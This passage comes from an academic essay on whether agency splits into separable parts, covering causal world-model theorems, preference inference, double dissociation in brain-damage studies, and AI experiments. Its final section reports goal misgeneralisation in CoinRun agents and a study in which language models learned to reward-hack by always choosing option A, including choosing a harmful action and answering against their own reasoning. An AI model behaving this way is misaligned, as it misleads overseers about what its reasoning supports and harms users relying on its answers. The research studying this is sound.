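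The colleague then adds that someone has infected every patient with a certain virus, and the doctor's switching point rises to about 44 per cent. Her decisions now imply a chance of 0.9, so she is acting as if the virus causes fever. If the colleague says instead that someone has painted a red rash on every patient, the switching point should not move, even if patients with a natural rash usually have a fever. Her decisions therefore show whether she treats something as a cause or a symptom of fever.

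Richens and Everitt prove that, for all but a few finely tuned environments, the best decisions under every such intervention and every random mixture of these interventions determine the whole causal model behind the system's utility, including its probabilities. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the model recovered from them may miss some weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions.

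The condition is demanding because the system must cope with interventions on every variable that matters, including ones it can't observe. The proof also assumes that the system's decisions do not influence those variables. This holds for the doctor's predictions but not for a taxi driver, whose trips change where she is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

Kenton and colleagues defined an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. An agent that adapted well to every possible change may need a causal model of its surroundings. If so, goal-directedness in this sense would require world-modelling, which would connect two components of agency. But a mouse seeking cheese on an icy floor might adapt only to changes in the ice and the cheese, and then it would not need to know about anything else.

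### Coping with many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, the system can get from any state to any other, and an action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A system has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability possible for any system.

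The theorem states that the policy of such a system determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a true probability of 0.8, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.018 |

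A system that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one must therefore still encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The bound is less informative about rare events. With a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0, it allows an error of about 0.0045 for an event with a probability of 0.001, so the model could assign that event a probability of zero.

A robot taxi illustrates how to extract the model. The taxi has a 0.8 chance of finding a fare each time it goes to the airport. Someone instructs it to press a red or a green button and then visit the airport ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds only if more than r of the visits produce a fare, and if it presses green, only if at most r do. The chance of seven fares or fewer is 32 per cent, and of eight or fewer, 62 per cent. A perfect taxi will therefore press red when r is 7 or less and green when r is 8 or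 more.

Someone who saw only the button presses could infer from this switch that the chance of a fare is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 visits and a switch at 80, the range would narrow to between 0.794 and 0.804. The button presses of a taxi with a failure rate of 0.5 reveal slightly less. In the ten-visit task, it still has to press red at 7 and green at 9, but it may press either button at 8. Repeating the procedure for other states and actions can build a model of the entire environment.

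Richens and colleagues prove that neither this method nor any other works if every goal has to be achieved at the next step. A taxi that only has to choose where it is most likely to find a fare immediately needs to rank the airport above the station, but it doesn't need to distinguish chances of 0.8 and 0.3 from chances of 0.08 and 0.03. So a system can pursue immediate goals perfectly without encoding the probabilities of their outcomes.

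Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error of the extracted models still shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would have predicted.

The original theorem covers only systems that observe the complete state of their environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) removes both restrictions, but a system that may choose at random must have a failure rate below one half. Some such limit is necessary because a taxi that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed half the time without any information about fares, and so always at least half as often as the best possible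 taxi.

These theorems establish that a policy *contains* the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the system might not use this information to plan. A huge table listing the right button for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in the table would predict a fare until someone carried out the extraction. Such a table would be impractical because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A system of reasonable size that succeeds at all of them probably has to work out its answers from something more compact. This is a good reason to look for a world model inside such a system, but finding one still takes experiments like those on Othello and Sokoban networks.

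### Recovering beliefs and desires from choices

The person who questions the robot taxi knows its goal, having just set it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage tried to recover beliefs and goals together. He considered preferences between *acts*, each of which gives some outcome in every possible state of the world. If these preferences satisfy his axioms, there are credences P and a utility function U such that the person always prefers the act with the higher value of

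Σ P(s) U(outcome of the act in s)

where the sum runs over the states s. Savage's theorem thus links coherence to something like world-modelling and goal-directedness, because anyone with coherent preferences chooses as if she had a definite set of beliefs and desires.

But the beliefs are unique only if an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose the two states are rain and dry weather, and a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it stays dry. Her indifference has at least two possible explanations.

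| Explanation | Credence in rain × value of £1 in rain | Credence in dry weather × value of £1 in dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Rain is as likely as not, and money is worth the same either way | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Rain is unlikely, but money is worth four times as much when it rains, because she will need a taxi | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The two explanations also predict the same preferences over every other bet on the weather, because going from the first to the second multiplies the value of every act by 1.6, which doesn't change their ranking. In general, one can lower the credence in a state and raise all the utilities in that state to compensate. Savage chose the representation in which utility does not depend on the state. The woman's preferences satisfy his axioms whichever explanation is true, so it doesn't follow from the axioms that he chose correctly.

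Outside evidence can help decide between the explanations. If the woman has read a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent, the Principal Principle favours the second. Ramsey's distant coin avoids the problem because the person doesn't care how it lands, but nobody can be indifferent to rain if it affects what they need.

Savage's theorem also doesn't connect a person's beliefs to the truth. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that chooses completely at random. Their theorem avoids this because it assumes that the system actually succeeds. They also describe a version in which the system does well by the standards of its own model. The procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this version assumes that the system has a model and still requires the questioner to know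 the goal.

### One policy, many planners

Savage also assumed that people choose the best act according to their beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a pair (p, R). The *reward function* R specifies how much she wants each result, and the *planner* p, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows her complete policy π looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

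A policy π is compatible with far too many pairs of planner and reward function to single one out. Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner can ignore rewards and always produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who can call or fold. If she calls, at least three pairs could explain her choice.

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Result |
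|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Calls |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Calls |
| Indifferent: calls whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Calls |

A friend who wants to help Alice should let her call in the first case and stop her in the second, while in the third it makes no difference. Watching more hands would not help the friend identify which case applies, because one can fill in the same three rows for every situation Alice might face. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has a related limitation, since it can give the same score for avoiding a reward as for seeking it.

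When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can compute the policy from any pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Constructing any of the three pairs in the table from the policy takes only a few extra lines of code, so these pairs are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the true pair also gives a pair of about the same complexity that produces the same behaviour.

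They argue, but do not claim to prove, that the true pair is more complex than the three pairs in the table. In one study, recalling the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such bias. The indifferent planner omits all this because it does not distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make.

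To choose a pair, we need assumptions that observation alone can't supply. The most common is that people usually choose what is better for them and make mistakes at random. This excludes the perverse planner, but it leads us to misinterpret anyone whose mistakes are systematic. If Alice calls too often because she overrates her cards, an observer who expects only random errors may conclude that she enjoys losing. Other researchers model particular biases, such as impatience, and infer their strength along with the person's preferences. This works better if their list of biases is right. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would eliminate the three pairs in the table, but it is easy to construct others that meet this requirement.

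Looking inside the system can also help. In a fuller version of the example, Alice has such a good hand that only four tens would beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. She might call because she wants his money and, judging by the cards, expects to win. Or she might call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence suggests that he has the four tens. As with rain and money, different beliefs and desires lead to the same choice. If Alice were a program, we could check whether its estimate of who will win came from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would need to know what the program's variables stand for, though, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain or a trained network.

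Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't separate planning from goals by observing behaviour unless we already know something about one of them. They don't show that the two are the same thing. Kenton and colleagues could identify a mouse's goal in their experiments only because they assumed that the mouse responded in the best way to every change.

### Which parts combine freely

Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis implies that a system's ability to model the world and plan places little restriction on its final goals.

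Designed planners support the thesis. The Bellman equation works with any reward function, and an engineer can make a chess program play to lose by changing the scores it gives to wins and losses, without changing the search. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is morally good and want to pursue it. Bostrom replies that even if full rationality includes such a motive, a system could predict and plan very well without being fully rational.

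The thesis has limits. A bacterium can't aim to win at chess, because it has no way of representing the game. Some goals are also much harder to plan for than others. A computer can quickly find the shortest route between two towns on a large map, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the longest route that visits no junction twice. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so training might still produce some combinations of goals and abilities far more often than others.

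Orthogonality is compatible with the theorems of Richens and colleagues, because *which* outcome a system pursues can vary freely even if the *range* of goals it can achieve depends on what it has learned about the world. For example, a taxi whose goal is to avoid passengers needs the same knowledge of the airport as one whose goal is to find them.

### Bridges, dependence and underdetermination

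| Result | What one has to know or assume | What follows | Kind of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues | The system keeps itself and its environment in good states | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it | Weak bridge, which even a doorstop satisfies |
| Richens and Everitt; Richens and colleagues | It succeeds under many interventions, or at many goals of several steps | Its policy contains an accurate model | Bridge, and one-way dependence |
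| Savage | Its preferences are coherent and its utilities do not depend on the state | It has definite credences and utilities | Bridge, if the assumption about utility holds |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Its complete policy | Almost nothing about its planner or its rewards separately | Underdetermination |
| Bostrom | Intelligence means skill at prediction and planning | Final goals can vary almost freely | Independence |

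The theorems of Richens and his co-authors come closest to doing for agency what the Principal Principle does for probability. They let us treat observable success at varied tasks as evidence about a world model that we can't observe directly, and they rule out broad, long-range competence in a system whose policy contains no such model. But they hold only under their assumptions, and there is no equivalent result for goals. A questioner who knows the taxi's goal can work out its model from its choices, but someone who knows only the choices can't work out the goal without first assuming how well the taxi plans.

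## Double dissociation: what it shows and what it does not

An observer who sees only a system's choices can't separate its planning from its goals, but may learn more if the system is damaged. If the damage destroys one ability and leaves another intact, the two may depend on different mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have long applied this reasoning to brain injuries to divide the mind into parts.

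### From one patient to two

A person with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run, because running puts more strain on the knee. This doesn't show that walking and running depend on different joints. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use this example to explain why a *single dissociation*, in which one ability fails and another survives, is weak evidence that the two are separate.

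In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes a similar case that the psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze if they had lost more than 15 per cent of their cortex, wherever the damage was, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half. A rat that had lost 30 per cent would therefore manage only the simple maze, even if it used the same tissue for both.

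In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the reason may only be that sight is more easily impaired. But if a second patient, with damage somewhere else, has normal sight and impaired touch, then sight isn't always the first to fail. Teuber called this pair of cases a *double dissociation*.

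Two patients with memory problems show what a second case can add. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information has to pass through short-term memory to reach the long-term store. Elizabeth Warrington later told her colleague Tim Shallice about KF, who remembered only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words normally. Shallice replied that this was theoretically impossible. KF's case showed that information must be able to reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store he had lost.

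KF's case refuted a supposed one-way dependence. No similar case could show planning without world-modelling, because planning requires a model by definition.

### What crossed scores rule out

Suppose two patients get these scores out of 100:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90 | 40 |
| Patient B | 40 | 90 |

The two tasks cannot both depend solely on one resource, such as attention, that helps with each of them. If they did, patient A's better performance than B on task 1 would mean that A has more of the resource. A would then do at least as well as B on task 2, but A does much worse.

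This argument assumes that more of the resource never makes either task harder. It also assumes that the same amount produces the same scores in both patients, so their minds must have worked in the same way before their injuries. The injuries must have taken something away without reorganising what was left, and neither patient can have found a new way to do one of the tasks. The gaps between the scores must also be too large to be due to chance.

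Shallice pointed out that it isn't enough for each patient to be better at a different task. Suppose task 1 is easy until most of the resource is gone, while task 2 gets steadily harder.

| Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95 | 80 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |

The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, yet a single resource explains all four scores. The first patient outscores the second on both tasks, so the scores don't cross in the way the argument requires. We have to compare the two patients on each task, as well as each patient's two scores.

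### Two kinds of learning

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, found a double dissociation between two groups of patients. They asked people to predict which of two outcomes, such as rain or sunshine, would follow a combination of cues. The cues only made each outcome more or less likely, so remembering a particular trial was little help and people had to learn gradually.

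Patients with amnesia learned the task normally but had severely impaired memory of the training session. Patients with Parkinson's disease failed to learn the task but remembered the session well. In experiments of this kind, patients with amnesia improve as quickly as healthy people, from 50 per cent correct (chance) to about 65 per cent after 50 trials. Amnesia results from damage to a circuit that includes the hippocampus, while Parkinson's disease affects the neostriatum. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that these regions support "separate and parallel learning systems".

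There is some doubt about what the task measures. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults, like patients with Parkinson's disease, did badly on it. Her results suggest that people solve it by explicit reasoning instead of by gradually forming a habit. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks depend on different things without showing what those things are.

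### Goal-directed action and habit in rats

The closest biological evidence about the parts of agency comes from an experiment called *outcome devaluation*. One version goes as follows:

1. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a particular food, such as pellets.
2. The rat then eats as many pellets as it likes for an hour, so it no longer wants them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. It therefore can't learn from the test itself that pressing brings food it doesn't want.
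4. On another day, the experimenter repeats the test after the rat has filled up on a different food. This controls for the effects of being full.

If the rat presses less after filling up on pellets than after filling up on the other food, its pressing depends on how much it wants the pellets. Psychologists call such pressing goal-directed. If the rat presses equally often after either food, they call the pressing a habit.

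This sense of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one used for the formal measures. A rat that presses from habit may still earn hundreds of pellets, so it could score highly for getting them on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Psychologists also use "autonomy" in yet another sense when they say that habits have "behavioural autonomy", meaning that the habits no longer depend on the value of the goal.

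In 2003 researchers at Cardiff University used this test on rats with damage to one of two regions of the prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic region or the infralimbic region just below it. They analysed ten rats with prelimbic damage, seven with infralimbic damage, and ten that had similar surgery without the toxin that caused the damage. Each rat learned to press one lever for one food, earning about 500 rewards, and a second lever in a different chamber for another food, earning only 50.

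| Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | Goal-directed | Habit |
| Prelimbic damage | Habit | Habit |
| Infralimbic damage | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

All three groups had pressed at similar rates by the end of training, so the damage hadn't simply slowed the rats. The rats with prelimbic damage could still tell which food they had eaten enough of. They refused it when the researchers offered it and went to the food tray less often, but they kept pressing the lever.

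The researchers called this a double dissociation, but it differs from the crossed scores of patients A and B because the test produces only one measurement. Pressing counts as a habit when the rat's appetite for the food doesn't affect it. A high score for habit is therefore a low score for goal-directed control, so the two scores must cross. If we score only how much appetite affects pressing, the rats with infralimbic damage score higher on both levers.

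The result still rules out a single resource that damage can only reduce. Rats with prelimbic damage were less sensitive to the food's value than undamaged rats, and rats with infralimbic damage were more sensitive. But a single balance between two influences would explain this if the two regions tip it in opposite directions. The researchers suggested that the infralimbic region lets habits override goal-directed control, while the habits themselves probably form in the dorsolateral striatum, deeper in the brain.

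Two parts of the striatum seem to oppose each other in a similar way. In a later experiment, rats learned to perform five actions in sequence. Loss of function in the dorsolateral striatum slowed learning, while loss in the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum sped it up. Unexpectedly, the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the prelimbic and infralimbic regions, played no part. The Cardiff results may therefore not apply to every kind of automatic behaviour.

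The Cardiff researchers damaged the brain before training began, so their experiment can't show whether a rat needs the prelimbic region only while it learns or also afterwards. In *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) describe the region's part in goal-directed action as temporary.

These experiments separate two ways of controlling an action. To press a lever in the goal-directed way, a rat must have learned that pressing produces pellets and must want pellets now. Goal-directed control therefore combines a small piece of world-modelling with a goal, and the experiments don't separate those two components. They also don't test whether the rat compares sequences of actions or has coherent preferences.

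### A network without separate modules

Brain injuries can also produce crossed scores in reading. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients, CAV and PW. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. One might conclude that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

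In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) obtained a similar pair of deficits from a neural network that had no such modules. The network had learned to convert the letters of 40 words into meanings, and the meanings into sounds. One set of connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning from its letters, and a second set, the "clean-up" connections, refined it. The network used both sets for every word.

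When Plaut removed 20 per cent of the connections leading from the letters, the network became much worse at abstract words than at concrete ones. When he removed 70 per cent of the connections leading to the clean-up units, it lost more of the concrete words. This happened because the network represented concrete words with more features, such as a colour or a shape, which the clean-up connections could use to correct a poor first guess. Abstract words had fewer features, so they depended more on an accurate first guess.

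This is consistent with the argument about crossed scores, which rules out only a single shared resource. Suppose that two tasks both use two resources. Task 1 takes six-sevenths of its score from the first resource and one-seventh from the second, and task 2 does the reverse. A patient with all of the first resource and 30 per cent of the second will score

- task 1: (6 × 100 + 30) / 7 = 90
- task 2: (100 + 6 × 30) / 7 = 40

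A patient with the opposite injury will score 40 and 90. Neither task has a module of its own, yet the scores match those of patients A and B exactly.

Bullinaria thinks his only disagreement with Plaut is about whether to call the two places that Plaut damaged "modules". If so, the dispute is verbal by Chalmers's test, since both agree about how the network works. Bullinaria adds that when a network is large and spreads its processing evenly, damage produces only single dissociations, if one controls for differences such as how often each item appeared in training. In small networks, a single unit may contribute so much to the processing that it acts as a module, and removing it can produce a deficit in either direction.

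Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network with only two sets of connections, one from letters to meanings and one among the meanings. They made 100 damaged copies, which they treated as 100 patients. Damage to the connections from letters usually harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. So damage to the same connections could produce either deficit. However, they counted a copy as having a deficit if it did worse on one kind of word than the other, the comparison that Shallice showed to be too weak.

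### Choosing the patients

Random damage can produce a double dissociation if researchers look at enough patients. Davies describes an experiment in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 13,720 ways, each time removing a random 1 per cent of its connections. By a strict standard, 126 of the damaged networks had lost irregular verbs (such as "go" and "went") but kept regular ones, and one had lost regular verbs but kept irregular ones.

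Based on these figures, the chance that two damaged networks picked at random would form a double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million. But neuropsychologists don't pick patients at random. Someone who searched through 1,000 such networks would have about a 7 per cent chance of finding both kinds. If many people searched and published only the most striking pairs, a reader might see several double dissociations that came from a single mechanism. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett, compares such cases to the two tails of a bell curve. Bullinaria notes that the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known.

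Better statistics solve part of this problem. *Wanted* (2003), by Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, sets out criteria for deciding when one patient's scores differ enough to count as a dissociation. In simulations, these criteria seldom misclassified a healthy person. But they can't correct for unreported patients, and random damage may produce a result extreme enough to meet them. Reporting every patient examined would help more. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that if regular and irregular verbs had separate routes, the two deficits might be about equally common. Their single network produced one deficit 126 times as often as the other.

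Davies replies to these objections that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociation to be a proof. Like most scientific evidence, it supports whichever theory explains it best. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 against a theory with two separate systems, and the observed pair of patients is ten times as probable under this theory as under its rival. By Bayes' theorem, the odds against the theory fall to 2 to 1, so the evidence is strong but the theory is still more likely false than true. Damage at different sites in the two patients can add support.

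### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce a double dissociation. For example, a careful typist might score 90 for accuracy and 40 for speed, and a hasty one 40 for accuracy and 90 for speed. The scores cross, though the typists may differ only in how cautious they are. The argument about a single resource doesn't cover this case because more caution raises one score and lowers the other.

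Dunn and Kirsner propose looking for a *reversed association*, in which two scores move in opposite directions between some cases and in the same direction between others. The first two typists' scores move in opposite directions. If a third typist scores 100 for both speed and accuracy, both her scores are higher than the careful typist's, so caution can't be the only difference among the three.

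*State-trace analysis* generalises this idea. One plots each person's score on the first task against their score on the second. If both scores depend on a single process, and more of it always moves each score in one direction, all the points will lie on a curve that either never falls or never rises. The three typists' points do not fit such a curve, because it would have to fall from (40, 90) to (90, 40) and then rise to (100, 100).

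This test needs weaker assumptions than the original argument, but it can still mislead if a process works best at a middle setting. Davies mentions networks in which a single number controls how strongly the units respond to their input. Lowering it favours new words over exceptions to the usual rules, and raising it does the opposite. If such a network does best at a middle value, its scores could show a reversed association even though only that number has changed.

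A reversed association also doesn't show that each task has its own mechanism. The example with two shared resources would produce one too, because two quantities vary in it.

### Three different conclusions

People use double dissociations to support three claims that need different evidence. The first is that two *concepts* differ, which requires only that their definitions pick out different things. The second is that two *properties* can vary independently, which requires actual cases of each changing without the other. The third is that two *mechanisms* are separate, which requires evidence about how the system works internally.

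Heat and temperature support the first two claims but not the third. Each can change without the other. Melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, and supercooled water gets warmer when shaking makes it freeze, even though no heat is added. But water doesn't have separate parts for heat and temperature, since both depend on the same molecules.

Shallice gives a similar example from vision. One patient might have a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but see well at 9 degrees, and another might have the reverse. Both points belong to one continuous map of the visual field, so this double dissociation would not show that the brain has separate modules for seeing at 9 and 15 degrees.

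Mechanisms can also be separate without producing a double dissociation. A person's two kidneys are separate, but they do the same job, and either can usually do it alone. Two mechanisms with different jobs may lie so close together in the brain that every injury damages both. Even in a system with modules, the dissociations may not match them. Based on damaging a simple electrical system piece by piece, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* argues that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules. Chater recommends judging each case on its merits, together with other evidence. He adds that even a single dissociation can challenge a theory. For example, some patients can read most real words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading.

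How strong a conclusion we need depends on why we want to divide agency. If we want to stop people confusing planning with goal-directedness, the concepts only need to differ. If we want to study the properties one at a time, they need to vary independently. If we want to remove a dangerous trait from a system and leave the useful ones alone, the mechanisms need to be at least partly separate. Even that may not be enough, because removing one part can change what the others do. When the Cardiff researchers damaged the infralimbic region, the rats lost a habit and also became more goal-directed than undamaged rats on the same lever.

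## Testing the division of agency in AI systems

Researchers can copy an AI system, alter one copy, compare it with the other, and repeat this thousands of times, which nobody could do with a patient. Because the copies start out identical, researchers don't have to assume, as they do when comparing patients, that two brains worked alike before injury. They can also retrain a copy, which may change its goals without damaging its abilities.

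### The right skill and the wrong target

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it by rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the networks still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skill in new surroundings but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one during training.

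A network can also collect the coin by accident, so its raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained network collected the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5 per cent of the time. Even that advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Varying the coin's position during training corrects the network's target. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), networks trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

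A single network may contain two targets. The CoinRun networks had an "actor", which chose moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the player stood at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved the player straight through it all 114 times the player reached it.

These experiments separate which target a system pursues from how skilfully it pursues it, but not skill from the degree of goal-directedness, since a network that always runs to the end of the level may be as goal-directed as one that always runs to the coin. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this by applying Orseau and colleagues' test to paths through a small grid. The test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent, and 7 per cent for a path on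 which the system got stuck because it had lost its skill.

If a network stores its target separately from its skill, researchers should be able to change the target without retraining the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of mazes. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A formula based on three distances correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The choice of target therefore depended partly on the maze.

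About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 grids of activations that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the point where the two routes parted changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. This edit worked less well far from the usual route to the top right corner, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit.

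Mini and colleagues describe these activations as representing a goal. But if the activations record where the cheese is, the edit may have changed only that record, and the network may still have been seeking cheese. The network would go to the same square whether the edit changed its goal or its record of the cheese's location. An experiment could distinguish the two by putting two kinds of food in the maze and looking for an edit that reverses the network's preference but leaves its record of both positions intact.

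### Language models that always choose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They trained small models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, and trained other copies on the same problems with the options shuffled. They then tested the models on problems with the correct answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 per cent of the test problems right after the shuffled training. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got about 26 per cent right and chose A 99 per cent of the time.

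The models had often worked out the right answer before choosing a wrong one. For the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, a second language model judged that the reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent after the shuffled training. Under a stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, the figure was 19 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it appeared with both methods.

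The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time. It also chose a harmful action in 84 per cent of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This looks more like a habit than a new goal, since "choose A" links a question to a response regardless of the outcome. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have an ability and not use it, but weaker evidence that the model pursues a different goal.

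Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* how easily a single ability can look like two. They trained a small model to answer questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", adopting each name about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Rewarding answers to questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

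The A and B questions were identical apart from their labels. The training changed only how often the model answered as Alice, which raises one score and lowers the other, much as caution makes a typist more accurate but slower. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the model had one ability for A questions and another for B questions.

### Ability and its use

If a system does badly at a task, it may lack the ability or may not be using it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues try to separate these explanations with the measure

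goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

where the achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time. To find the achievable result, the researchers asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose that towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers average 16.8, and the model's towers average 16.2. The model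 gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of an achievable 1.8, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 or earlier, 30 times on each version of each task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. The larger task's longer text did not explain the decline.

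In another task, the models had to build two towers of similar height despite random disturbances. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but they did no better than the other models on the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the whole task but performed nearly as well as their separate skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of the models.

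The contrast resembles a double dissociation, but the formula could produce some of it. Estimated ability helps determine the denominator, so if the researchers overestimate a model's ability, its goal-directedness score falls. Measurement errors alone could therefore make able models look less goal-directed. The method also assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. Finally, a model trained to give short answers may be pursuing brevity instead of the tallest tower.

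Changing the prompt gives a more direct test. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers encouraged it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. If it measured single blocks equally well under both prompts, that would be good evidence that the prompts changed only how fully it used its abilities.

### The ten pairs

The five parts of agency form ten pairs, and each pair has two contrasts, since either part can be high while the other is low. In the table, "measured" means that researchers measured both parts, or rough substitutes for them, in the same artificial system. "Thought experiment" means a real or imaginary example whose description shows the contrast without measurement. "Autonomy" means unsupervised operation.

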